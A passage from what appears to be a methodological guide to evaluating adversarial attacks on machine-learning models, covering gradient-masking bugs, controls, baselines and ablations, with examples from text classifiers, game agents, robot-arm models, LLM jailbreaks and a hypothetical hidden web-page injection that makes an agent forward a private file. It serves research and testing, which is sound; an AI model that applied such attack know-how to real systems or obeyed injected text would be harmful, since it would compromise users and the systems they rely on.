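Even a well-established attack needs these checks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) chose AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and says it is popular partly because it checks convergence automatically. AutoAttack includes two versions of AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size. Pintor and colleagues found that, against a defence with very noisy gradients, these two versions left accuracy at 35% and 28%, while the original attack with its faults repaired left 9%. The repaired attack's search was still unfinished or stuck on some inputs, so even 9% may be too high. In unlimited-budget tests on six other published models, AutoPGD failed on two to five images out of ten for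 five models and on all ten for the sixth.

Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't prove that a program has none. Even if the tests find no fault, a different attack may still do better. The list of known faults also keeps growing. Later work cited in *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews this literature, found gradient masking under some settings of TRADES, a well-established way of training robust models. It also found flawed gradients in evaluations of defences that clean up images with a diffusion model.

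### The Sabre case

Sabre, a defence against adversarial examples, was accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examined Sabre's evaluation and found clear signs of gradient masking.

Attacks on the Sabre defence had been failing because of a bug in the original evaluation code. Correcting a single line cut Sabre's robust accuracy to zero.

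In response, Sabre added a component that its paper hadn't described, and the new version contained a second bug. Anyone who repairs an attack or its target should therefore run the checks again.

The Sabre team was testing a defence, so it had reason to be pleased when attacks failed. Someone presenting the first attack on a new kind of target, with a similar bug in the code, might mistake a low success rate for modest success against a difficult system. In both cases, the success rate alone would not reveal that a working attack would succeed on every input, but the researchers could look for signs of gradient masking, such as a flat loss curve, without a rival method.

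### What changes for text, language models and agents

The routing generator receives only the classifier's scores, so the tests for vanishing and noisy gradients don't apply to it directly, but it can run into a similar problem. If the classifier rounds its scores to whole percentages, most single-word changes may leave the score unchanged, and the generator then has nothing to guide it. To check for this, the researcher can try a sample of single-word changes and count how many change the score. She can use the test for discarded successes without changing it.

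*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that practical attacks on text search a finite list of candidates. Their success rate may therefore level off because they have reached the end of the list, and doubling the queries won't reveal that. To check for convergence, the researcher should lengthen the list as well.

She can also take a document on which the generator failed and test every alternative that differs from its best attempt by one choice. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) proves, for a similar search, that finding no improvement in a complete sweep establishes a local optimum, but finding none in a sample of candidates does not. The sweep must be one in which nothing changed, because a change late in a pass can make an earlier choice worth changing again. A single full pass is therefore not always enough, contrary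 to the claim in *GreedyPixel* (2025), which describes an attack that alters images one pixel at a time. For a 200-word document with 20 candidate replacements per word and a best attempt of five edits, there are 19,600 ways to remove or swap one edit. Testing them all is feasible for a few documents, although it would miss a successful combination that requires two swaps at once.

Attacks on large language models often have no perturbation limit, so the curve has to be plotted against the number of attempts or queries instead of the perturbation budget. The unlimited-budget test also has no clear pass mark for these models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* points out that even unconstrained attacks can't break them without considerable manual effort, and that automated attacks typically succeed well under 100% of the time on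 undefended models. A success rate of 70% therefore doesn't prove that the attack has a bug.

A white-box attack on text can do worse than a black-box one without any fault in its code, because gradients help less when the attacker has to swap whole words. Rando and colleagues describe current searches over text as extremely inefficient and close to random, and say that the best attacks often come from human experts.

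Loss curves can mislead because the loss is often only a stand-in for the attack's goal. Many jailbreaks maximise the probability that the model begins its answer with an agreeable phrase, but the model can do that and still give no useful help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that responses did not become more harmful as the optimisation went on. However, it included only responses that a judge had already counted as successes, so harmfulness was high from the start and had less room to rise. Researchers should plot judged success beside the loss, since more steps may improve one and not the other.

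The same attack on an agent, a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Carlini and colleagues advise first testing randomised defences with the randomness fixed. Researchers can do much the same with agents by resetting the agent's environment before each run and fixing its random choices where the system allows. If the attack still never works, they should check for faults in the attack or the test set-up before concluding that the agent resists it.

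A direct instruction can replace the unlimited budget. Suppose an attack hides text in a web page to make an agent forward a private file. The researchers can first have the user ask the agent to forward the file. If the agent can't do it because the test environment has no working email, the attack will score zero however good it is.

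## Constructing comparisons when no rival method exists

The routing generator's valid edits misrouted 32% of the eligible documents, and the researcher has checked the result and found no bug. She still can't tell whether 32% is a lot, because she doesn't know how many of the same documents a cruder method would have misrouted. She can find out by adapting an attack built for a different setting, or by building controls, which are comparisons designed to rule out a simpler explanation of the result. She needs controls in any case, but a good adapted attack is usually harder to beat, so it makes sense to look for one first.

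### Checking that there really is no rival

Researchers can miss earlier attacks if they search only under the name of their own application. A search for attacks on document routing, such as sending letters to the right department, may find nothing. In general terms, though, the attacker sees a classifier's scores and replaces a few words in a text to change its label. TextFooler and GeneticAttack, the word-replacement attacks that Morris and colleagues re-examined, do this to film reviews. They would work on letters with little alteration, so a reviewer would be right to ask for a comparison with them.

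In a real paper, then, the routing researcher would have a rival method to compare with. The rest of this invented example ignores those attacks, so she has only controls, as would someone attacking a truly new kind of input.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked game-playing agents by controlling their opponent. They named the closest earlier work they knew of, a study that set self-driving cars against a hostile car, and explained why their setting differed. Driving is partly cooperative, so another road user may be able to exploit even the best possible driver. Gleave and colleagues therefore chose games in which one side's win is the other's loss. Readers can check such an explanation more easily than a bare claim to be first.

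### Adapting an attack from a nearby setting

The easiest part of an existing attack to change is its objective, the quantity that the search maximizes or minimizes. An attack that lowers the score of the correct sentiment for a film review could be changed to lower the score of the correct department for routing, with most of the code left as it is. Sometimes the new target is already a kind of model that existing attacks can handle. Certain models that control robot arms choose each part of a movement from 256 possible values, which makes them a kind of image classifier, so an ordinary classifier attack will run on them.

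Matching the attacks' constraints takes more care. Suppose the older attack can change any number of words, but the comparison allows only five. Stopping it after five changes would be unfair if its early changes only help in combination with later ones, so the limit has to be part of the search from the start. Both attacks also need the same list of replacement words and the same validity review. Otherwise, the effect of looser constraints could be mistaken for a better search, as happened with TextFooler.

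The third possible change is to the attacker's access. An older attack that needs less information than the new setting provides will leave some of it unused. One that needs more must be reworked, and nobody can predict how much performance it will lose. Suya and colleagues' results for image classifiers give a sense of the range. Within 10,000 queries, the best attack that used only the predicted label succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks that used the full list of scores almost always succeeded. For a classifier that returns a single score, a good attack's success rate could fall anywhere between the two, so it is worth adapting both a label-only attack and a full-score attack.

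In other cases, each attacker has knowledge or access that the other lacks. For example, one can query the target but has no data, while the other has the training data but can't send queries. Fenaux and Kerschbaum rank neither above the other. Their survey also suggests a way to adapt attacks from one setting to the other, because attacks prepared without access to the target were almost as potent as better-informed ones when the attacker knew enough about the training data or the training process. A stand-in model trained on similar data may therefore make up for some of the missing access.

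### A simple combination that beat a published attack

A researcher can also build a rival method by combining existing parts. Suya and colleagues did this for ODS-RGF, a published attack on image classifiers that uses stand-in models on the attacker's own machine to choose the directions in which it probes the target. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF had compared it with Square Attack, which makes random changes to an image and keeps those that help. Square Attack uses no stand-in models, so ODS-RGF had an additional resource in that comparison.

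Suya and colleagues used a simple method to give Square Attack the same four stand-in models. They first made adversarial images against the stand-ins and tried them on the target. They then ran Square Attack as usual on the images where this failed. They tested this combination, Hybrid-Square, under the original paper's conditions.

| Attack | Uses stand-in models | Success rate | Average queries |
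|---|---|---:|---:|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs 46% fewer queries than plain Square Attack but fails on a few more images. It fails more often than Hybrid-Square and needs more than ten times as many queries. Hybrid-Square's low average query count suggests that its first step was enough for most images. The stand-in models clearly helped, but an attacker could benefit more from them without the new method.

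Suya and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. It covers one set-up, and the query counts exclude computation on the attacker's own machine. Still, the idea behind the combination was published before ODS-RGF, so the original paper could have included the comparison.

Anyone presenting a first attack can run the same kind of test. If the threat model gives the attacker something that older methods lack, the researcher should adapt one of those methods to use it, as simply as possible, and test how well it works. Suppose the routing attacker also had a thousand old letters labelled by department. The researcher could train a stand-in classifier on them, find edits that fool it, and try those edits on the real classifier before starting any search.

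### Equal tuning and equal time

An adapted attack needs as much tuning as the new one. If the researcher tries 40 settings of her generator but runs the adapted attack only once, with its default settings, some of the gap in their results will come from the difference in tuning. She should try the same number of settings for each attack, on the same development documents, and choose the best by the same rule. The paper should say how many she tried.

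Comparing attacks at equal budgets can also mislead if the budget is measured in the wrong unit. Suya and colleagues studied transfer attacks, which prepare an adversarial image on stand-in models and then send it to the target. Papers usually compare these attacks after the same number of steps. With 100 steps each, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images.

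The usual number of steps was also too small. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. Stopping the attacks once they fooled the stand-in models would have hidden this, because that happened almost immediately, while their success against the target was still rising. Someone adapting a transfer attack as a baseline could easily make this mistake and report that their new attack beats it, when the baseline simply hadn't run for long enough.

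Suya and colleagues recommend giving attacks equal running time instead of an equal number of steps. For a black-box attack like the routing generator, a real attacker may run short of queries, in which case both methods should get the same number of them. She should also report running time if it differs much between the two methods.

### Controls and the explanations they rule out

The simplest control leaves every input unchanged, which shows how often the target fails without an attack. In the routing test that rate is zero, because the test uses only documents that the classifier routed correctly, and the classifier always gives the same answer to the same document. In many other tests, the target may fail even when nobody attacks it. A robot may drop the cup, or a language model may comply with a forbidden request on the tenth try.

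The do-nothing control also matters when the score is the target's accuracy under attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) ask language models to write programs that attack 75 defences for image classifiers, and measure how well the programs' images fool each one. Even if a program returned every image unchanged, the classifier would still get some wrong. An attack that lowers accuracy to 80% has therefore achieved little if the defended classifier started at 82%, but more if it started at 95%.

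The next control is one random change of the same size as the attack's. If random changes cause as many failures as the attack, the target is fragile to disturbances in general, and the attack's way of choosing changes adds nothing. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, made this comparison on an agent trained to play the video game Pong from screen images. They altered the pixels of every frame, either with random noise or with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. Random noise had little effect on the agent's play up to 0.02 per pixel and did serious damage only at 0.05 or more, while FGSM succeeded with changes of 0.001.

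"The same size" needs a definition. Kos and Song drew their noise from between zero and a maximum, so the changes were all in the same direction and averaged half the maximum. FGSM moves pixels by the full amount, up or down. The difference hardly matters here, because noise with 20 times the maximum still did less harm than FGSM, but it could have affected which one looked stronger if the results had been closer. In the routing test, the random edit should replace as many words as the generator replaced in the same document (five where the generator failed) and draw the replacements from the same list.

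Most attacks try hundreds of changes, which gives them an advantage over a single random change. Random search with the same compute budget removes that advantage. If it succeeds as often as the attack, the number of tries is enough to explain the attack's success.

But "random search" covers very different methods. The crude version draws a new random edit for each query without using earlier results. The better version, which the routing researcher uses, starts with a random edit, changes part of it at random, and keeps the change if the score for the correct answer falls. Square Attack is of this second kind, and Suya and colleagues count efficient random searches among the best attacks on classifiers that return all their scores. A control called random search could therefore be trivial to beat or close to the state of the art, so researchers have to state which version they used.

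A strong general-purpose search can also weaken claims about how an attack works. Carlini, Rando and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-free searches can break many of the defences in their benchmark. If a language model's program breaks one of these defences, that doesn't by itself show that the model understood the defence or found its particular flaw.

### Errors that already exist

Naturally occurring errors are another kind of control. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and looks for an input that the model already gets wrong. The routing classifier misroutes 100 of the 1,000 unaltered documents. An attacker who can submit any document, and who picks at random from documents like these, therefore has a 10% chance of success with each. The chance of at least one success after $n$ documents is $1-0.9^n$, or about 65% after ten and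 90% after 22.

Whether this control is relevant depends on the threat model. If the attacker only wants some document to be misrouted, the generator adds little, because they could wait for the classifier to make a mistake on its own. If they want one particular complaint to be misrouted, the 100 misrouted documents don't help, because the complaint isn't among them. In that case, ordinary variation in the same document is a better control. The researcher could ask colleagues who know nothing about the classifier to improve the wording of each letter, changing no more than five words. If their edits caused nearly as many letters to be misrouted as the generator did, ordinary editing would be enough to explain the failures.

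That would be bad news for the office and worth publishing, but it would be a finding about the classifier and would offer little support for the generator.

### Changes that lose their aim

Random changes may differ from an attack's changes in more than their aim. An image attack might produce sharp patterns that spoil the picture, while random noise of the same size looks like harmless grain. The attack could then cause more failures than the noise simply by damaging the image more. A better control keeps the attack's perturbation but stops it from matching the input. With an image, the researcher can turn the perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserves the sizes and texture of the pixel changes but moves them from where the attack put them. If the upside-down version causes far fewer failures, general damage to the image can't explain the result.

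For the routing test, the researcher could take the words that the generator inserted into one letter and use them to replace words of the same grammatical type in another letter from the same department. This would show whether the generator mostly relies on unusual words that cause misrouting wherever they appear. Moved words will make a letter nonsensical more often, so she should measure the misrouting rate before and after the validity review.

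An attack can also target particular moments. Kos and Song wanted to disturb their Pong agent less often, so they applied FGSM only when the agent's running estimate of how well it was about to do passed a threshold, meaning that the agent was close to scoring. The control applied FGSM to every tenth frame regardless of what was happening. The timed attack disturbed 120 frames in an average game and the control disturbed 125, so the number of disturbed frames can't explain why the timed attack did much more damage.

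The control leaves one other explanation open. Several disturbed frames in a row may do more harm than the same number spread out, whenever they occur. The timed attack's frames probably came in runs, since an agent that is close to scoring in one frame will usually still be close in the next, but the control disturbed only every tenth frame. When Kos and Song calculated a perturbation every tenth frame and kept applying it to the frames between, it worked as well as calculating a new one for every frame. A tighter control would keep the runs and move them to random points in the game.

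### Opponents that win without standing up

Gleave and colleagues used several of these controls together and added one of their own. Their targets were agents that control simulated robots in two-player contests. Each had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against old versions of its opponents. The attacker couldn't directly change the target's inputs or inspect its internals, but could control the other robot. Gleave and colleagues trained a new opponent, the adversary, for 20 million steps against each fixed target, rewarding it only for winning.

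In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. The adversary, playing the blocker, won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker trained in the same way as the runner. The adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over, usually without the two touching.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary won simply because the runner fails whenever its opponent does something unfamiliar. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move at all, and each won less than 1% of games. They also compared activity inside the targets' networks with their activity against ordinary opponents. The adversary produced the least typical activity, but the random opponent's was only slightly more typical, so unusual network activity alone was not enough to make the runner lose.

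In a penalty shootout, the same two controls won between 30% and 50% of games. The goalkeeper wins whenever the ball stays out of the goal, so even a motionless one wins when the kicker misses. An adversary that won half its games would have looked impressive compared with the controls in the running game, but in the shootout it would have done no better than a motionless goalkeeper. Researchers therefore need to run the controls again for each task.

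The ordinary blocker had trained against many versions of the runner, while the adversary trained only against the one it would face, so the adversary might simply have learned to block that particular runner better. This is hard to believe because the adversary lies on the ground, but Gleave and colleagues also tested it. They hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position, and changed nothing else about the game.

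| Blocker | Wins when the runner can see it | Wins when the runner can't see it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | At most 1% |

A runner that can't see an ordinary blocker does worse. Against the adversary, the runner lost 86% of the time when it could see its opponent and won 99% of the time when it couldn't. If the adversary were simply a better blocker, blinding the runner would have preserved its advantage or increased it, as it did for the ordinary blocker, so the adversary must have needed the runner to see it. This is much stronger evidence about the method than the adversary's 39-point lead over the ordinary blocker, because the test removes the runner's view of the adversary, which the attack is supposed to work through, and leaves the adversary's body in the way.

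The result applies only to that adversary. Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against it, which cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%, and trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first had, but by tripping the runners up. Because the same training procedure found a different weakness, an explanation that holds for one adversary has to be tested again on the next.

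Comparison with ordinary opponents also showed where the attack was weak. In a sumo contest between humanoid robots, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other targets, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponent did. The attack performed poorly with four-legged robots. Random and motionless opponents almost never win at sumo, so if they had been the only comparisons, even a 45% win rate would have looked like a success.

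These figures somewhat favor the attack, because Gleave and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of training settings, adjusted other settings by hand, and reported the best of five training runs for each adversary. But they also favored the ordinary opponents by using whichever one won most often against each target. The random search used the shootout and the humanoid sumo contest, not the game in which the adversary scored 86%.

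### A first attack on robot models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked models that move a robot arm based on an instruction and a camera image. They placed a small coloured patch in the camera's view and measured how often the robot failed its task. They tested four versions of OpenVLA, a public model, each trained for a different set of ten simulated tasks, and ran every task 50 times.

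An action has seven parts (three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper), and the model picks a value for each from a fixed list. Wang and colleagues argued that ordinary attacks are poorly suited to such models. Neighbouring values on the list differ by only about 0.007, so making the model pick a wrong value may barely change how the arm moves. They designed one new objective, UADA, to make the action as different as possible from the correct one, and another, UPA, to send the arm in the wrong direction.

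They compared these with untouched images, random noise and UMA, an attack carried over from image classification. They also made two sets of patches, one from simulated data and one from recordings of real robots, and tested both on the simulated tasks. The table gives average failure rates. Ranges cover attacks on one part of the movement and on three.

| What the camera sees | Patches made on simulated data | Patches made on real-world data |
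|---|---:|---:|
| Untouched image | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| UMA, the adapted classifier attack | 99.5–99.8% | 73.8–78.8% |
| UADA, new | 99.8–100% | 96.8–100% |
| UPA, new | 89.7% | 70.7% |

With untouched images and no attack, the robots fail nearly a quarter of their tasks. They fail 46.3% on the set with the longest tasks, so a 60% failure rate under attack there would be much weaker evidence of the attack's effect than the same rate on the easiest set, where they fail 11.6%. Random noise adds under five percentage points on average, mostly from one set of tasks where failures rose from 15.3% to 28.8%. The other three sets hardly changed. Together the two controls establish that the patches, rather than arbitrary visual clutter, cause most of the failures.

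Wang and colleagues' comparison with random noise doesn't show which attack is stronger, because all the attacks beat it by more than 40 points. The comparison with UMA, the adapted attack, is more informative, and its results are mixed. On simulated data, UMA already made almost every task fail, which left UADA little room to do better. Suya and colleagues warn that, with image classifiers, a test reveals little about which attack is stronger when every attack scores close to 100%. The patches made on real-world data provided a harder test, and there UADA beat UMA by more than 20 points. UPA would have looked like a success if compared only with random noise, but it did worse than UMA in both tests, even when both attacked the same three parts of the movement.

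They also report how far each attack pushed the arm's actions from the correct ones, as a share of the largest possible error. On simulated data, with one part of the movement under attack, UADA reached 21.0% and UMA 14.1%. This supports the claim that UADA causes larger movements, which matters for safety even if both attacks make the task fail. But UADA is optimised for almost the same quantity, so the measure favours it. The failure rate on the harder test is more independent evidence.

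On a physical robot arm, patches made with UADA succeeded in a little over 43% of 100 trials across three tasks. Interpreting that figure also requires the arm's failure rate without a patch, because the simulated robots often failed even without one.

### The routing generator against its controls

The researcher runs her controls on the same 900 documents as her generator. Two reviewers check every apparent success without knowing which method produced it. Random replacements are more likely to spoil the meaning of a letter, so she would understate her generator's advantage if she reviewed its successes but not the controls'. She would exaggerate that advantage if she reviewed only the controls. All the results are invented.

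| Method | Queries per document | Valid misroutings out of 900 | Rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No change | One | 0 | 0% |
| One random edit | One | 18 | 2% |
| Random search | Same limit as the generator | 90 | 10% |
| Generator | Full limit | 288 | 32% |

She should report a gain of 22 percentage points, the difference between the generator and random search. The generator succeeds 16 times as often as a single random edit, but that ratio mixes the effect of a better method with the effect of many more tries. Random search accounts for eight of the 30 points between the generator and the single random edit, because it gets the same number of queries as the generator and can build on its own progress. The other 22 come from the way the generator chooses words and replacements. Finding out which of those choices matters would require testing variants of the attack.

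The document-by-document comparison that helps find bugs is worth repeating here, because some of the 90 documents that random search misrouted may not be among the 288 that the generator misrouted.

A control provides only a minimum standard for an attack. The generator beat random search by 22 points, but the table doesn't show how much better another method could do. If half the 900 documents can be misrouted within the rules, the generator has found 64% of them. If nine in ten can be, it has found about 36%, and a good competing method might double its score.

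## Ablation studies: finding which parts of the attack matter

The routing generator beats random search by 22 percentage points. Unlike random search, it chooses which words to change and what to replace them with. To find out how much each choice contributes, the researcher can run an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces part of a method. She doesn't need a rival method for this, because she compares her generator only with variants of itself.

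### Removing, replacing or randomising a part

An ablation study starts with a list of the attack's parts. The list should include everything the paper presents as new, and also any ordinary feature that might be responsible for the results, such as restarting from a fresh random edit when the search gets stuck. If restarts produce most of the successes, readers need to know that, even though restarting isn't one of the paper's contributions.

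Some parts of an attack are easy to remove. A generator that restarts when it gets stuck will still run with the restarts switched off. But it can't run without some rule for picking words, because it has to change something. An ablation can change such a part instead of removing it, as noted in the instructions for *AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that plan ablations.

If the attack can't run without a part, the researcher can randomise that part or replace it with a simpler rule. For example, picking words at random shows whether it matters which words the generator changes. Picking the rarest words in the document, which takes no queries, shows whether her rule for choosing words is better than an obvious one. Her generator could well beat the random version but only tie with the rarest-word version, which would mean that the choice of words matters but her rule is no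 better than picking the rarest ones.

For the routing test, she randomises each part separately, then both together. Randomising both turns the generator into the random search that misrouted 10% of the documents.

### Giving each variant a fair chance

Removing part of the attack usually frees some of the compute budget. Suppose the limit is 1,000 queries per document, and the generator uses 200 of them to find which words most affect the classifier's scores. A variant that picks words at random doesn't need those 200 queries, so it should use them for its search instead. Otherwise, the researcher will blame worse word choice for a drop in performance that is partly due to a shorter search.

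The right unit for the budget isn't always obvious. *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that searches for new attacks on image classifiers by combining ten basic mathematical operations at random. Two filters discard hopeless candidates before the system tries them on a classifier. In the main search, the filters discarded all but 0.028% of about 125 billion candidates.

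In their ablation, Fu and colleagues ran the classifier on 100,000 candidates for each version of the search. At the main search's pass rate, the version with both filters would have had to generate about 360 million candidates for 100,000 to pass, while the version without filters needed only 100,000. Counting classifier runs makes sense because running the classifier was the computationally demanding step, which the filters were meant to reduce. Authors should still report which resource they held equal.

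Each variant also needs its own settings. Suppose the generator ranks the possible replacements for each word and tries only the best three. Without the ranking, the variant tries three random replacements, which is too few. It misroutes 7% of the documents at that setting, but 12% when the researcher lets it try 20 replacements per word. (These figures are invented, like all the routing results.) Without retuning, she would have reported that the ranking adds 25 percentage points instead of 20. The 7% should have made her suspicious, because random search, which has neither part, misroutes 10%.

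Beating the untuned variant shows very little, because no attacker would use it. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises comparing a method with the strongest reasonable alternative and says that beating a strawman is worth almost nothing. His advice concerns baselines, but it applies just as well to variants, which the researcher builds herself and usually hopes will perform worse than the full attack.

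Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have a similar problem when they measure how much a component matters. They often replace its output with zero or its average value, which can disrupt the rest of the network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using whichever constant leaves the network performing best, and proves that the measured loss is then never larger than with zero or the average. The equivalent for an attack is to compare the full version with the best version that lacks the part being tested.

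### When two parts need each other

After retuning each variant, the researcher has four success rates. Random search, which uses neither rule, misroutes 10% of the documents. The generator misroutes 12% with only the rule for picking words, 11% with only the rule for picking replacements, and 32% with both.

Removing A lowers the generator from 32% to 11%, a loss of 21 points, and removing B lowers it to 12%, a loss of 20. The losses add up to 41 points, but the full generator is only 22 points better than random search. If she reported that A contributes 21 points and B contributes 20, she would be counting most of the gain twice.

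The part she counts twice is the interaction, the gain that appears only when A and B work together. Writing $r_0$ for the success rate with neither part, $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the rates with one, and $r_{AB}$ for the rate with both, the interaction is

$$r_{AB}-r_A-r_B+r_0=32-12-11+10=19.$$

On its own, A adds two points to random search and B adds one. If their effects added up, the full generator would reach 13%. It reaches 32%, so the other 19 points come from the combination. This is plausible, since a replacement has little effect unless it is a good one and is made in a word that the classifier uses.

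### When two parts do the same job

Now suppose that A alone had reached 30% and B alone 29%, with the other two rates unchanged. Removing A would lower the success rate by three points, and removing B would lower it by two. Someone who saw only those results might conclude that neither part matters much and drop both, and the success rate would fall to 10%. Removing just one part has little effect because the other alone gives nearly the same improvement as both together.

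| Invented result | Parts that need each other | Parts that do the same job |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither part | 10% | 10% |
| A alone | 12% | 30% |
| B alone | 11% | 29% |
| Both parts | 32% | 32% |
| Loss from removing A | 21 points | 3 points |
| Loss from removing B | 20 points | 2 points |
| Interaction | 19 points | −17 points |
| Average gain from adding A | 11.5 points | 11.5 points |
| Average gain from adding B | 10.5 points | 10.5 points |

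The last two rows average what each part adds to random search alone and what it adds when the other part is already there. These averages conveniently add up to the full 22 points, but they are identical in the two cases, so readers of a paper that reported only the averages couldn't tell whether the parts depend on each other or duplicate each other.

If A and B duplicate each other, the researcher may prefer to publish the simpler attack. A generator with A alone would misroute 30% of the documents, and the two points that B adds may not justify its extra code and queries. Krishnamachari recommends reporting a method's drawbacks beside its main result, and gives the example of a 3% improvement that increases the overhead tenfold.

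A negative interaction can also appear because success rates can't exceed 100%. If each of two parts raises the rate from 10% to 70%, the pair can't raise it by 120 points, even if the parts do completely different jobs. When the full attack succeeds almost every time, the ablation is worth repeating with a smaller budget or a harder target.

### One part at a time, or every combination

Testing every combination of an attack's parts takes four versions of the attack if it has two parts and 16 if it has four. Researchers therefore often remove parts from the full attack one at a time, or add them one at a time to a basic version. Either shortcut needs only five versions for an attack with four parts.

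The attack in *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) trains a network to generate images close to the target's decision boundaries, where the target's answer changes from one class to another. It then looks for the generated image most like the original. Moraffah and Liu began with a basic network and added three training criteria one at a time, in a fixed order. Against one image classifier, the success rate rose from 62.2% to 67.9% when they included adversarial examples in the training, to 86.4% when they also rewarded closeness to a boundary, and to 92.3% when they also rewarded variety.

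The gains of 18.5 points from closeness and 5.9 from variety may depend on the order in which Moraffah and Liu added them, because variety always came after closeness. If they had reversed the order, variety would have spread out images that weren't yet close to a boundary, and might have added less. In the first routing example, A adds two points if it comes first and 21 if it comes second.

Fu and colleagues also added their techniques one at a time, starting from plain random search, and each version generally found better attacks than the one before. They warn that the techniques may interfere with one another and that a combination may gain more than the sum of its separate gains. For that reason, they say, the improvements they plot don't measure how effective each technique is. (Their ablation covers the system that searches for attacks. They didn't take apart the attacks it found.)

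Removing parts one at a time works well as a first pass. *ScanBank* (2021) used this method to choose image alterations for training a model to find figures in scanned theses. It recommends the method for weeding out harmful alterations, but does not claim that it finds the best combination. If removing any one of several parts barely lowers an attack's success rate, the next step is to remove all of them together. The attack can do without those parts if its success rate holds up, but a collapse means that they were compensating for one another when removed singly.

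Removing parts doesn't rank them by importance either. *YouRA* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports that removing any of four components significantly lowered the system's score, but adds that these tests "do not rank the components".

Testing a chosen subset of the combinations is a compromise between the shortcuts and the full set. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components with only eight of the 16 combinations, switching on the fourth component only when one or three of the others were on. This keeps each component's average effect separate from the interactions between pairs, but it mixes some of those interactions together. For example, the interaction between the first two components can't be separated from the interaction between the last two. In the routing examples, only the interaction distinguished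 the two cases, so a researcher who suspects that two parts depend on each other should test all four combinations of that pair.

Combining every component doesn't always give the best result. *ScanBank* notes that two image alterations that each do well in their own ablation could do worse together.

### Recording which inputs each variant solved

Some attacks run several older attacks on the same input and succeed if any one of them does. If the researcher records which inputs each older attack succeeded on, one run of each is enough to calculate the success rate of every combination. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) gives results for each attack in its pool on its own, for the best combination of each size, and for the pool with one attack left out.

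The same records are useful when the variants come from a single attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that ablations in jailbreak papers typically don't say which prompts each variant solved, so readers can't work out how much the variants overlap. In the second routing example, the full generator misroutes 288 of the 900 documents and the variant with A alone misroutes 270. All of the 270 could be among the 288, or none could, so running both versions could misroute anything from 32% to 62% of the documents. If the true figure is near the top of that range, adding B replaces most of the failures found with A alone instead of adding a few more.

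### PivotAttack

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) attacks text classifiers that return only a label. It first looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that keeps the classifier's label from changing. To test a candidate group, it keeps those words fixed, masks other words at random, and checks how often the label stays the same. It then replaces the words in a good group with near-synonyms.

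The ablation tested the attack on an older kind of neural network with a limit of 100 queries, using Yelp business reviews and a set of film reviews. Each of the three variants changes a part of the attack rather than removing it. The first uses a random pivot set. The second fixes the limit on how much of the text the attack may change, which normally varies during the attack. The third takes the remaining words in random order once the pivot words run out, instead of using the attack's earlier measurements.

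| Version | Success on Yelp reviews | Success on film reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full attack | 16.8% | 50.6% |
| Random pivot set | 13.7% | 46.0% |
| Fixed limit on changes | 14.4% | 47.2% |
| Remaining words in random order | 16.6% | 50.2% |

The choice of pivot set made the most difference, and the order of the remaining words made hardly any. Liang and colleagues suggest that attacking the pivot words is usually enough. The smallest difference, 0.2 points, is about two reviews in a thousand and may be due to chance, since the results are averages of three runs without confidence intervals.

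The two larger losses are harder to interpret. Finding the pivot set can take up to 80 of the 100 queries, while choosing one at random takes none. Liang and colleagues don't say whether the variant with a random pivot set could use those queries for the rest of the attack. If it couldn't, part of its loss comes from having fewer queries to attack with.

The variant with a fixed limit has a stricter limit than the full attack. The full attack's limit is 10% of the words plus an allowance that shrinks as the attack uses up its queries, with a cap on the total. The variant's limit is only the 10%. Its lower success rate could therefore come from the tighter limit rather than from the limit no longer adapting. Testing a variant fixed at the cap would help separate the two explanations.

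A second ablation, with 300 queries, removed parts of the search for the pivot set. Skipping the repeated sampling that refines the choice lowered the success rate by 1.6 points on Yelp and 3.5 on the film reviews. Skipping a final check on the chosen set lowered it by only 0.4 and 0.3 points, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the attack rarely needing that check. Reporting how often each part is used helps, because a part that affects only 2% of the inputs can't change the success rate by more than two points.

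The full attack succeeded on 15.2% of the Yelp reviews in this second ablation, down from 16.8% in the first, even though it had three times as many queries. Liang and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is as large as the loss they measured on Yelp from skipping the repeated sampling.

### An attack on intrusion detection

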